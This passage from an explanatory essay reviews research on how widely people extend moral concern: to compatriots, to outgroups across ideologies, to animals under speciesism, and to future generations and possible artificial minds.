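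The samples probably matter less. Online panels in poorer countries tend to attract educated people, and graduates there are slightly less universalist, so panels should exaggerate favoritism in those countries. But a gap of 1.4 points is too small to account for much.

The two studies still disagree about which countries favor their own the most. China shows strong favoritism in both, and Nigeria shows little. But Canada and Venezuela, where favoritism was among the strongest in the experiment, are in the middle of the survey's ranking, and Pakistan shows little favoritism in the experiment and a lot in the survey. Across the 33 countries in both studies, the two rankings correlate at only about .25. The experiment had about 400 people in most countries, so chance can explain only part of the mismatch. It is fairly safe to say that nations differ in how much they favor compatriots, but neither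 ranking can safely be used to predict how a ruler from a particular country would behave.

Which task better resembles a ruler's situation depends on what is scarce. If he had more than he could ever use but still had to choose between his own people and foreigners, he would be like the survey respondents, and ordinary favoritism would deprive foreigners of a great deal. If there were enough for everyone, helping foreigners would take nothing from his own people, so he might help them even if he cared about them only a little. Unlike a ruler, though, the survey respondents could not keep any of the money.

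## Rating scales of the moral circle and the dispute over ideology

The money experiments and the Global Universalism Survey covered only people, because animals cannot be paid. Psychologists use rating scales to find out where people place animals, forests and criminals relative to their own families. Respondents give up nothing when they answer, but a scale can include almost any kind of being. Research with these scales has also contributed to a political argument about whether people on the left care more about strangers and animals than about their own relatives.

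### Thirty beings and four circles

Early studies of the moral circle had people mark which beings were inside it and which were outside. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, objected that concern comes in degrees and created the Moral Expansiveness Scale to measure them. Respondents place each of 30 beings at one of four levels:

- **Inner circle (3 points):** the being deserves the highest concern, and the respondent feels obliged to ensure its welfare.
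- **Outer circle (2 points):** it deserves moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- **Fringes (1 point):** it deserves minimal concern, and the respondent has no obligation to it.
- **Outside (0 points):** it deserves no concern, and feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical".

Each of the ten categories can score up to 9 points, so the total is between 0 and 90. The table shows the 30 beings by category, the average scores of 117 Americans in the first study, and the answers of an invented respondent, Elsa.

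| Category | Beings | Average | Elsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 8.9 | 9 |
| Ingroup | fellow citizen, person from the neighborhood, co-worker | 6.4 | 6 |
| Revered people | charity worker, national leader, soldier | 5.4 | 5 |
| Marginalized people | person with a mental disability, LGBT+ person, refugee | 5.4 | 6 |
| Outgroup | person of another religion, supporter of an opposing party, foreigner | 4.5 | 4 |
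| High-sentience animals | dolphin, chimpanzee, cow | 3.9 | 5 |
| Environment | old-growth forest, coral reef, national park | 3.5 | 3 |
| Low-sentience animals | fish, chicken, bee | 2.6 | 3 |
| Plants | apple tree, rose bush, redwood | 2.5 | 3 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **44.2** | **45** |

Elsa got her 5 points for high-sentience animals by putting the dolphin and the chimpanzee in the outer circle and the cow on the fringes. Suppose Frank puts all 15 humans who aren't villains in the inner circle and everything else outside. He scores 15 × 3 = 45, the same as Elsa, although he has no concern for any animal. The total is therefore a poor guide to whom a person leaves out, which matters most for the question about rulers. The step from 0 to 1 is roughly the difference between Ben, who gives the foreigner no weight, and Ada, who gives him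 a little, but it adds only as much to the total as the step from 2 to 3. The scale also has no level below zero, so Carl, who wishes the foreigner harm, would give the same answer as Ben.

In the first study, people who rated their ingroup higher also tended to rate the outgroup higher (a correlation of .64). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that caring about one's own group comes at the expense of outsiders, although some of the correlation may only reflect a habit of choosing high or low answers regardless of the question. Concern for the outgroup was only weakly related to concern for low-sentience animals (.26) and not reliably related to concern for the environment (.15).

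Villains averaged about 0.37 points each. Since any place inside the boundary earns at least one point, participants must have put villains outside it at least 63% of the time. They showed much more concern for a supporter of an opposing party than for villains. How a ruler treats his opponents may therefore depend on whether he sees them as political rivals or as terrorists.

### What the scores predict

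Crimston and colleagues tested whether their scale could predict something that older ones can't. They compared it with measures of which moral principles people emphasize, how central being moral is to their self-image, and how much they value things like equality and world peace. Among 119 Americans, adding the new scale to these measures explained another 8% of the variation in whether people put global humanitarian goals ahead of national ones, and another 8% for goals concerning animals and the environment. It explained another 3% to 4% of the variation in how willing people said they would be to donate a kidney or an inheritance.

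In a more extreme scenario, 289 people imagined a dictator who would wipe out a group unless someone volunteered to die in its place. They said how many members would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. The groups ranged from people in their hometown to ants and coral reefs. People with wider circles were more willing to die (a correlation of .25), but once the researchers accounted for 17 other measures, the scale explained only another 2% of the variation. The instructions for the scale originally mentioned sacrifice, which could have inflated the link. Crimston and colleagues removed the word in later studies, and the correlation stayed about the same.

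All of these sacrifices were hypothetical. In the one test of actual behavior, 89 Australian students could stay after a laboratory session to write in support of legal personhood for a chimpanzee named Tommy. Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of writing by 6%, so Elsa's odds would be about 1.8 times those of someone who scored 35. The estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval extends down to no effect. Chimpanzees are also among the 30 beings on the scale, and writing a few lines takes a few minutes. The scale seems to measure something real about people's concern, but this test is weak evidence of what they would give up for the beings they rate highly.

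### Ten beings instead of thirty

*Moral expansiveness short form*, by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, presents a quicker test. It keeps one entity from each category, the one whose ratings best tracked the category as a whole. The ten are a family member, a fellow citizen, a person of another religion, a charity worker, a person with a mental disability, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree.

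They randomly assigned 518 Americans to the long or the short version, and the two versions predicted answers on self-sacrifice and global priorities about equally well. But scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable. People averaged 57% of the maximum on the short version and 52% on the long one, because most of the ten beings in the short version scored higher than the categories they represented. For example, the dolphin averaged 1.48 points, compared with 1.30 for dolphins, chimpanzees and cows together. The short version was also only moderately stable when people took it twice.

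The choice of beings affects the political results too. On the long version, economic conservatives had somewhat narrower circles (a correlation of −.25), while on the short version the link was too weak to distinguish from chance (−.08). Crimston and colleagues think the link weakened because the short version dropped politically sensitive beings such as refugees and national leaders. With only about 260 people per version, chance could explain much of the difference, but the choice of beings still matters. For instance, neither version includes a fetus, although the 2016 paper mentions fetuses as being at the margins of people's moral boundaries. Adding one would probably widen conservatives' circles relative to liberals'.

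### Students in 36 countries

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the long version to 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries. Most were students, with an average age of about 22, and 63% were women. The average score was 45.9, close to that of the first American sample.

Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries, compared with 8.4% for universalism in the Global Universalism Survey. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between countries, while the standard deviation between individuals was about 13. The average sample had around 160 people, so chance alone would typically shift a country's average by about a point, which is too much to meaningfully rank countries with similar averages. Students in different countries may also be more alike than the general populations of those countries, in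 which case the study understates national differences. Kirkland and colleagues analyzed only total scores, so they couldn't determine whether people everywhere rank the kinds of being in the same order.

The researchers had expected economic inequality to narrow people's circles by eroding trust. Within countries, people who trusted others more did have wider circles, and people who saw a larger gap between rich and poor had narrower ones. But the differences were tiny. Someone one standard deviation more trusting than average scored about 0.9 points higher out of 90. Women scored about 1.4 points higher than men. Older people and people less conservative on economic issues also scored slightly higher.

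Differences between countries were harder to explain. Actual income inequality, wealth, prosperity, homicide rate and level of democracy didn't predict a country's average score. Kirkland and colleagues argue that trust helps explain differences between countries too, because countries where people saw a wider wealth gap had less trust, and lower trust went with narrower circles in their statistical model. However, a country's average level of trust didn't predict its average score directly. Most of the evidence is about which individuals have wider circles, with little on which kinds of society produce them.

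To compare averages across languages, researchers also need the same level of concern to produce the same answer in every language. If a language's phrase for "moral obligation" sounds like a legal duty, its speakers may put fewer beings in the inner circle without caring any less about them. A difference of 2.6 points amounts to moving two or three of the 30 beings by one level, so small differences in wording could produce it. Comparisons within a country are safer because everyone in a sample reads the same words. But Kirkland and colleagues note that even there, the picture of nested circles may lead people to judge beings relative to one another, when the researchers want to know how much concern each one gets.

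### Seven studies of liberals and conservatives

According to Graham et al. (2017), most people probably feel both that they should care more about those close to them and that they should extend concern as far as they can. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) tests whether liberals and conservatives balance these two feelings differently. Here "liberal" has its American meaning, roughly the political left.

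Their first three studies used questionnaires filled in by between about 3,400 and 14,200 visitors to a research website. Conservatives expressed more love for their families and less for their friends, but both correlations were tiny (.065 and −.065). They also expressed less love for all other people, and this correlation was larger (−.20). Conservatives also placed more value on national security (.46) and less on goals such as world peace and equality (−.41). They identified more with their country (.28) and less with humanity as a whole (−.34).

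In the next two studies, participants chose between pairs of animations of moving dots, which were meant to be unrelated to politics. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to prefer dots that held a fixed shape to dots that moved separately (correlations of .20 and .15). Waytz and colleagues see this as a sign of a deeper preference for tight structures over loose ones that also shapes people's social circles. This idea is speculative, because they originally designed the experiments to test something else and the preference for fixed shapes accounted for very little of the link between ideology and social preferences.

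The last two studies included nonhuman beings. In study 3a, 131 Americans each divided 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, which ran outward from immediate family through friends, compatriots and all people on all continents to mammals, other animals, alien lifeforms, plants, rocks and "all things in existence". Conservatives gave more of their units to humans (.32), while the most liberal participants divided theirs about equally between humans and nonhumans. When participants described how people should ideally divide the units, each side's answer was much like its own division, so neither seemed to regard its pattern as a failing.

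Study 3b repeated the task with 263 people, who could hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation was much weaker (.14). Waytz and colleagues also report that liberals and conservatives gave out similar totals. This is very weak evidence, because the totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, and with a range that wide, a correlation depends almost entirely on the few people who gave the largest totals.

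Waytz and colleagues recruited their participants online, and most were liberals. They found a similar pattern in a representative American survey and in countries such as Canada and Australia, though results in Eastern Europe were more mixed.

### What the heatmap shows

Study 3a became famous for two heatmaps, one for liberals and one for conservatives, drawn on 16 rings that run from immediate family at the center to all things in existence at the edge. The hot spot is near the center for conservatives and near the edge for liberals. Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used the heatmaps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their friends and family.

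The heatmap can't support this claim because it doesn't show how anyone divided the 100 units. It comes from a separate task, in which participants clicked on the ring that best represented how far their moral circle extended. Suppose Elsa gives 60 units to family and friends, 30 to other people and 10 to animals and plants. Her circle reaches as far as plants, so she clicks on the fourteenth ring, "all living things in the universe including plants and trees". The heatmap shows only her click near the edge, although she gave most of her units to family and friends.

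The misreading is partly the original paper's fault, because its caption says the heatmaps show the "highest moral allocation". An article on Patheos accordingly explained them as average allocations of the 100 units, though one on Big Think described the clicking task correctly.

The allocations don't settle the matter. Waytz and colleagues report them mainly as averages for humans and for nonhumans, which don't show how much liberals gave to their families. The instructions also described the 16 categories as non-overlapping, so units for "all living things" didn't include one's family. But the phrase naturally includes everybody, so some participants who put units there may have meant to cover their relatives too.

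### How a fixed budget changes the picture

A fixed number of units creates a further problem, which would remain even if every category were clear. Suppose that at 20 Elsa cared only about her family and her compatriots. By 40 she also cares about foreigners and animals, and she cares as much as ever about the others. If she could hand out as many units as she liked, she might answer like this:

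| | Family | Compatriots | Foreigners | Animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited units, age 20 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Unlimited units, age 40 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Out of 100 units, age 20 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Out of 100 units, age 40 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

With unlimited units, Elsa's concern for her family stays at 100. With a fixed budget, it seems to fall from 62.5 to 50, but only because she now divides the units among more beings. Anyone who widens their circle will appear to care less about their family in a fixed-budget task, even if their concern hasn't changed.

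A fixed budget, like the $1,000 in the Global Universalism Survey's questions, also hides how much someone cares overall. Unlimited units and open ratings have the opposite weakness, because people can give more to one group without giving less to another, and one person's 100 may mean the same as another's 10. When time or money is limited, people do face that trade-off, and Elsa's family might get less of both at 40 than they did at 20.

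### Wider circles with family still at the center

Law, Bae, Young and Syropoulos tested the claim about liberals with both kinds of measure in 2026. (Young was also an author of the 2019 paper.) Their paper, *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), covers three sets of data:

| | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 1,000 Americans, nationally representative | Short Moral Expansiveness Scale |
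| Study 1b | 3,201 Americans from four earlier online samples | Longer version that included artificial intelligence |
| Study 2 | 899 adults, with similar numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives | Ratings of concern, then a division of 100 points |

In all three studies, every ideological group gave the most concern to its ingroups. When participants could rate each being independently, those who cared more about distant beings did not care less about close ones. Dolan reports that in the representative sample, people who rated human outgroups higher also rated their relatives slightly higher. Liberals had wider moral circles because they gave more concern to beings such as marginalized people and the environment. When participants had only 100 points to divide, liberals gave more than conservatives did to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, but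 they still gave family and friends the most.

Law told Dolan that ideology often explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant beings, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about .17. In the representative sample, only the most conservative group showed no clear gap between concern for insiders and concern for outsiders, because its members gave their relatives somewhat less concern. This pattern didn't reappear in study 2, so it may have been a fluke.

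These results are good evidence against the claim that liberals put strangers before family, but weaker evidence that liberals and conservatives care equally about their families. In the study that introduced the short form, family members scored an average of 2.98 out of 3, which leaves little room to measure a difference. Two people could both put a sister in the inner circle even if one would sacrifice far more for her than the other would. The 100-point task avoids this ceiling, but any extra concern for distant beings automatically lowers the family's share.

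The left–right gap may reflect beliefs about who can be harmed as much as differences in how far concern extends. In twelve studies, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues) found that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment. These beliefs predicted moral judgments and charitable behavior, and usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than differences in moral principles did. If such beliefs contribute to the gap, two people who are equally willing to protect victims could still place the same being in different circles.

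### Ideology and behavior in 42 nations

Most of this research relies on Americans' descriptions of themselves. *Political Ideology, Cooperation, and National Parochialism Across 42 Nations* tests whether the difference appears in choices about money and in other countries. It uses the experiment described earlier, in which people could give each partner up to 10 units. Participants also placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly conservative) to 10 (strongly liberal).

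Liberals gave slightly more to everyone and favored compatriots slightly less, but the correlations with liberalism were only .03 and −.02. Favoritism toward compatriots averaged 0.29 units, with a standard deviation of 1.25. At a correlation of −.02, a person one standard deviation more liberal than average favored compatriots by about 0.025 units less, which is less than a tenth of the average favoritism.

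Liberals and conservatives differed more in how they described themselves. Liberals identified more with the world (.11), in every nation except Taiwan, and less with their own nationality (−.07). Even these correlations are small, well below those Waytz and colleagues found for similar questions among visitors to their website, who had sought out a site about morality and may take their politics unusually seriously. But many people in the experiment may have treated partners alike simply because they had settled on a fair amount to give, which has nothing to do with ideology.

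The link between ideology and favoritism was statistically significant in only six nations, and the link between ideology and overall giving in four. The other nations may have had links too weak for their samples to detect, since most samples had about 400 people and reliably detecting a correlation of .03 takes almost 9,000. Comparing nations is more informative, and it shows that both links were stronger where people were richer and governments more effective, just as universalism was more closely related to political opinions in the rich West than in poorer countries.

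"Left" and "right" also mean different things in different countries, and a single question can't separate views on the economy from views on immigration or religion. Still, these results give only slight reason to expect a future ruler from the left to treat foreigners better than one from the right would, and almost none if the ruler came from a poor or badly governed country. The experiment didn't include animals, so it can't show whether liberals' greater stated concern for them would hold if acting on it cost them money.

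## Animals: stated concern and actual treatment

Animals far outnumber people, so a claim about how a ruler would treat most beings is mainly a claim about animals. Most people say animals matter, but most also pay others to raise and kill them for food. This could mean that people give animals no real weight, or that they give them a little but rarely act on it.

### How many animals there are

About 8.2 billion people were alive in 2024. That year, people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food, according to *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a summary of United Nations data by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The number of animals slaughtered grew by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population.

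Governments record fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate the numbers. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) and *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) divide the recorded tonnage by estimates of what individual fish weigh. For example, a million tonnes of 20-gram fish is 50 billion fish.

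| | Killed or caught in a year | For each person alive that year |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals (2024) | 88 billion | 11 |
| Farmed fish (2019) | 124 billion (range 78–171 billion) | 16 |
| Wild-caught fish (2019) | 980–1,900 billion | 125–245 |

The fish estimates leave out shrimp, and the farmed figure also leaves out fish that die before slaughter. All three rows show deaths in a year, not animals alive at one time. A chicken raised for meat usually lives only several weeks, so far fewer are alive at any moment than people kill in a year.

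Counts of wild animals are much rougher. Common estimates are tens of billions of birds, at least trillions of fish and perhaps 10¹⁹ insects, and any of these could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Scientists disagree about whether insects feel anything, but even without insects, humans make up less than 1% of the animals alive.

### Measuring speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being less weight because of its species. Philosophers introduced the word to criticize the practice, but in *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2019), Caviola, Everett and Faber study it as an attitude that varies from person to person. They tested 27 statements on 1,108 Americans and kept six, including "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

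The average speciesism score was 3.64, slightly below the midpoint of 4, so the typical respondent mildly rejected speciesism. Scores were stable when people retook the test four weeks later (a correlation of .88). Yet in a later sample of 242 Americans, only 6% were vegetarian. Statements about whether it is wrong to eat animals also measured a separate attitude, only moderately related to speciesism (a correlation of −.35). Many people apparently reject speciesism in general without concluding that they should stop eating animals.

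More speciesist people scored higher on sexism (.41) and racism (.32), and lower on empathic concern (−.46). They also scored higher on social dominance orientation (.42), which is support for some groups ranking above others. Men averaged 3.82 on speciesism and women 2.91, and education made no difference. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with dark personality traits show less concern for animal rights* that a separate study linked psychopathy and sadism to stronger belief in human dominance over animals.

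Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a prejudice like other prejudices and stems from the same preference for hierarchy. The link between speciesism and racism was no longer significant once they accounted for social dominance orientation, a measure of that preference, which fits their view. But correlations of this size are compatible with many people treating all humans as equals and ranking every animal far below them.

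### One person or a hundred dogs

People can agree that animals count for less than humans and still disagree about how much less. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 622 adults and children aged 5 to 9 whom they would save in an emergency. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one human.

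*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adults put humans first because they think humans are smarter. In the study, 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards heard a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so, but all could feel the same pain. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. Adults put the human first more often than children did, even when the monkey was just as smart. Adults also tended to save the smarter of two humans or two monkeys, so both species and intelligence mattered to them.

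*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection than animals even when those humans cannot suffer. This matters for extrapolated volition because learning that an animal thinks and feels as much as a human does might lead people to give it more weight, but most adults would probably still put the human first. The children's answers suggest that how strongly people prefer humans is partly learned, though a child who chooses dogs in a story may just be thinking of a pet.

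The widest cross-cultural evidence comes from an online game. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. Each player saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The preference for sparing humans over pets was one of the three strongest, along with sparing more lives and sparing the young. It was much weaker in a group of countries made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Players did, however, spare a lone criminal less often than a lone dog.

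The players had sought out a website about driverless cars, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. The only animals in the game were cats and dogs, which most players probably like better than hens.

Someone who would save one human over 100 dogs values a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a human's, if they add lives up. But people can seem much more generous to animals in other tasks. Caviola and colleagues had 140 Americans divide 100 points between a charity for humans and one for animals, then donated $100 according to the answers. Either charity would spare one individual a day of suffering for $10. The animal charity got 32 points. By the formula used earlier for the $1,000 questions, this gives an animal's suffering nearly half the weight of a human stranger's.

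Part of the difference must come from the task, since the money wasn't the participants' own and people asked to divide a sum often avoid extremes. But people may also weigh suffering and death differently. In the studies reported in Myers, Preston and Sanborn's *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025), 472 participants judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it, while for humans the difference was much smaller or went the other way. Once the researchers accounted for beliefs about the victims' minds, species mattered less for suffering than for death. A person may therefore care very little whether a pig lives but considerably more whether it is in pain.

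Participants also favored some animals over others. When Caviola and colleagues offered the same choice between charities for dogs and for pigs, participants gave dogs 69 points and pigs 31. They did believe dogs were smarter and suffered more. But they also gave severely mentally disabled humans 72 points and chimpanzees 28, although they thought the chimpanzees were more intelligent and no less able to suffer.

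### What people say about farm animals

Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* summarizes a 2025 survey of 20,996 people in 23 countries about speciesism, animals' feelings and reasons for eating meat. People in Eastern countries agreed more with putting human needs first and using animals as resources, while people in Western countries were more likely to believe that animals feel pain and emotions. In both regions, women and people with more liberal views were less speciesist. The samples weren't fully representative, and the survey left out Africa and the Middle East.

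*The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing*, a 2026 paper based on 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, reports that in every country, the moral standing people gave a being was most closely related to how sentient they thought it was. If beliefs about sentience affect moral concern, persuading people that hens suffer should lead them to give hens more weight. But it may be that people who already care about hens are more willing to believe that they suffer.

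Support for animal welfare can be almost unanimous when researchers ask about it directly. In *Public perception of animal welfare in Iran*, 96% of 325 participants said that the welfare of farmed animals mattered to them, and 97% said it was important to have laws that protect animals. 88% said they would pay more for higher welfare standards if they could afford it.

Agreement this broad is not very informative. People give up nothing by agreeing, few want to sound cruel, and "welfare" can mean anything from a bigger cage to no cage. In the Iranian question about paying more, which includes a phrase about affording it, respondents also decide for themselves what counts as affordable.

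### Votes and purchases

Voting gives people a way to act on their concern. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very tight confinement. In 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming that would also have covered imports. According to *Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy*, which uses data from 23 countries, support for animal welfare is higher where farm animals have stronger legal protection, though laws may influence attitudes as well as result from them.

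Many Californians who voted for the ban had presumably been buying the products it outlawed. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a shopper who pays more for eggs bears the whole extra cost and helps very few hens, while a law helps millions of hens and makes everyone pay. Still, a single vote hardly affects the price the voter will later pay, so voting also lets people express a value at little expense to themselves.

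People show much less concern for animals in what they buy. *Why consumers might swap beef for poultry meat in 2026* (Agriland, 2026) reports that meat production rose again in 2025, with poultry reaching 156 million tonnes and pig meat 129 million. It also describes a UN forecast that tight household budgets could push shoppers from beef toward poultry. A cow yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so shoppers who switch to save money cause many more animals to die, though probably few of them think of it that way.

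If someone refuses to pay to spare an animal, their weight for it is low but not necessarily zero. Suppose eggs from uncaged hens cost 10 cents more each and a hen lays 300 a year. Sparing one hen a year in a cage then costs $30. Ada, who gives a hen a weight of 0.01, will pay if she thinks the year outside the cage is worth more than $3,000 to the hen. With a weight of 0.0001, she would have to think it was worth more than $300,000. She also has to believe that the label is accurate and that her purchase affects how many hens live in cages. If she doubts either, she may buy the cheaper eggs even with the higher weight.

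### How calling an animal food changes its standing

People's concern for an animal can also change with how they think of it. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. They may have eased their discomfort about eating a cow by deciding that cows matter less.

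Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tested whether the label "food" has this effect even on people with nothing to feel guilty about. They told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, a country none of them had visited. There were four versions of the story:

| Version | Does the animal die? | Do people kill it? | Do people eat it? |
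|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Accidental death | Yes, in storms | No | No |
| Collected meat | Yes, in storms | No | Yes |
| Hunted meat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Participants thought the animal would suffer less from harm if local people ate it, but whether people had killed it made no difference. Those who thought it would suffer less also thought it deserved less moral treatment.

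This is weaker evidence about moral standing than people often assume. The food label clearly lowered ratings of suffering, but its overall effect on moral concern was not statistically significant (*p* = .097). The claim that it lowered concern depends on an indirect path, in which the label reduced perceived suffering and perceived suffering went with concern. The experimenters randomly assigned the label but not the beliefs about suffering, so the second step is only a correlation. Each version also had only about 20 participants.

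People don't always give the animals they eat the lowest ratings. In Iran, 94% said the welfare of cattle was important and 92% said so of chickens, compared with 87% for dogs and 52% for pigs. Islamic law forbids eating pork, so most Iranians don't eat the lowest-rated animal. Religion and familiarity can evidently matter more than whether people eat an animal.

### No weight or a little weight

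Most people probably give animals some weight, at least when it comes to suffering. If they were like Ben toward animals, they would see no reason to spare an animal pain, even when doing so required no sacrifice. That is hard to reconcile with how they judge torture, how they divide donations and how Californians voted. The weight may be very small, and people seem to give less of it to an animal's life than to its pain.

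Some other arguments for hidden concern are less convincing, such as the argument that meat eaters wouldn't play down animals' suffering unless it troubled them. Bratanova and colleagues found that people played down the suffering of a tree kangaroo they would never eat, so people may simply stop thinking about an animal's feelings once they think about its flavor.

Ignorance also can't be the whole explanation for how people treat animals. In the 23-country study, people who believed more strongly that animals feel pain were less speciesist, but they were also more likely to call eating animals normal, natural and nice. The researchers suspected that they were justifying their diet to themselves. If so, teaching people about animal minds could lead them to find more justifications for eating animals, as well as to treat animals better.

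Cheap substitutes for meat would provide a better test of whether people care about animals. Suppose a shop sells two burgers with the same taste and price, one made from beef and the other animal-free. Ada, who cares about cows, will always take the animal-free burger, while Ben, who doesn't, will pick at random. If the animal-free burger costs five cents more, only someone like Ada will buy it. If it costs less, both of them will, so a mass switch to cheaper substitutes would show that price and habit had kept people eating meat, but not that they cared about cows.

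Real shoppers may also distrust a new food for reasons unrelated to animals. Researchers could avoid this problem by selling the same burger to everyone and telling a random half how many animals it spares. The information should raise sales if ignorance holds people back, but make no difference if they give animals no weight. If sales rose further as the price fell, that would show how much people are willing to pay.

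Caviola and colleagues ran a crude version of this when they offered British students a free snack after a study. Of the 98 students, 72 chose peanuts or rice crackers over beef jerky or pork crackling. Few of them were likely to have been vegetarians, so many meat eaters must have passed up meat when an alternative was free and familiar. Those who took the meat were somewhat more speciesist, with an average score of 3.47 compared with 2.98 for the rest. But many students may have chosen peanuts because they liked them better.

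A good result for beef might not hold for chickens and fish. They make up most of the animals people kill, and respondents to the Moral Expansiveness Scale showed less concern for them than for cows.

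## Future people and artificial minds

Animals far outnumber the people alive today, but people not yet born and artificial minds could one day outnumber both. Artificial minds are AI systems or digital people with experiences of their own, if such things are possible. Neither group can argue its own case today. Future people don't exist yet, and chatbots learn to write from human text, so a chatbot's statement that it is suffering is poor evidence of whether it is.

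### How many there could be

Newberry (2021) estimates in *How many lives does the future hold?* that the expected number of future lives is about 10³⁰, more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived. This figure is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. A 1% chance of 10³² lives would alone give an expected number of 10³⁰. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the largest scenarios, in which humanity survives for millions or billions of years, spreads to other galaxies and lives mostly in digital form.

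Newberry considers the estimate robust because someone extremely pessimistic about those scenarios would still get about 10²⁸. But someone who thinks digital people are impossible could get a far lower number. Even without digital people or space travel, many people could live in the future. If the population stayed near 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million would be born each year. Over a million years, that comes to 100 trillion people, roughly a thousand times as many as have ever lived.

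Future people and artificial minds also overlap, since most of the people in Newberry's estimate would be digital. Someone who cares about future generations but gives no weight to minds that run on computers would leave out nearly all of those people.

### Uncertainty and lower weight

People can neglect the far future because they doubt their help will reach it or because they care less about the people who will live then. Suppose Grace and Hugo can each save one life today or pay into a fund meant to save 10 lives in 500 years. Grace cares about people in 500 years as much as people today, but she thinks the fund has only an 8% chance of surviving that long, so she values it at 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 lives. Hugo is sure the fund will work, but he gives people in 500 years only 8% of the weight he gives people today, so he also values it at 0.8 lives. Both save the life today. If someone could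 guarantee that the fund would work, Grace would switch and Hugo would not.

The distinction matters for extrapolated volition. Better knowledge could remove Grace's doubts, but it wouldn't by itself give Hugo a reason to care more.

Surveys about saving lives have trouble distinguishing a lower weight on future lives from beliefs about the future. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) asked people in about 3,000 American households to choose between programs that saved different numbers of lives now and later. For the median respondent, saving one life today was worth as much as saving 6 in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. That is a discount of about 7% a year over 25 years and 4% a year over a century. But some of those who always chose the present explained that society would find other ways to save people by then, which is a belief about the future. *Measuring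 Intergenerational Time Preference* (Frederick, 2003) put the question in other ways and found much less discounting, and in some versions hardly any.

In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues studied 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. They measured how steeply each student's generosity fell with social distance and how strongly the student preferred rewards now to rewards later. Students' concern for future generations was more closely related to how they treated socially distant people than to how impatient they were. This makes it more plausible that people neglect future generations partly because they give their interests less weight, although neither measure captures doubts about whether help would arrive.

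### Ratings by distance in time

The most detailed work on the far future comes from Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025), who ran eight studies with 6,866 Americans. Participants rated seven statements such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time." In the first of the main studies, 903 people rated them on a scale from 1 to 7, once for each of four distances in time. The order made a large difference:

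| Distance shown first | Average rating for 100 years ahead | Average rating for 10,000 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 6.10 | 5.52 |
| 10,000 years | 6.13 | 6.05 |

People asked first about generations 10,000 years away gave almost the same answer as people asked first about those 100 years away. People rated distant generations lower mainly when they had already rated nearer ones. Syropoulos and colleagues think that people overstate their concern for distant generations when they have nothing to compare them with. The statements are also hard to disagree with, so a first answer may show little more than approval of thinking ahead.

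In later studies, participants saw all the distances side by side, up to a million years, and answered on sliders from 0 to 100. Ratings then fell steadily with distance. But in each sample, 17% to 23% of participants gave high ratings at every distance. A high rating was one above the sample's average for the nearest generation (about 79) or, in the last two studies, one of at least 75.

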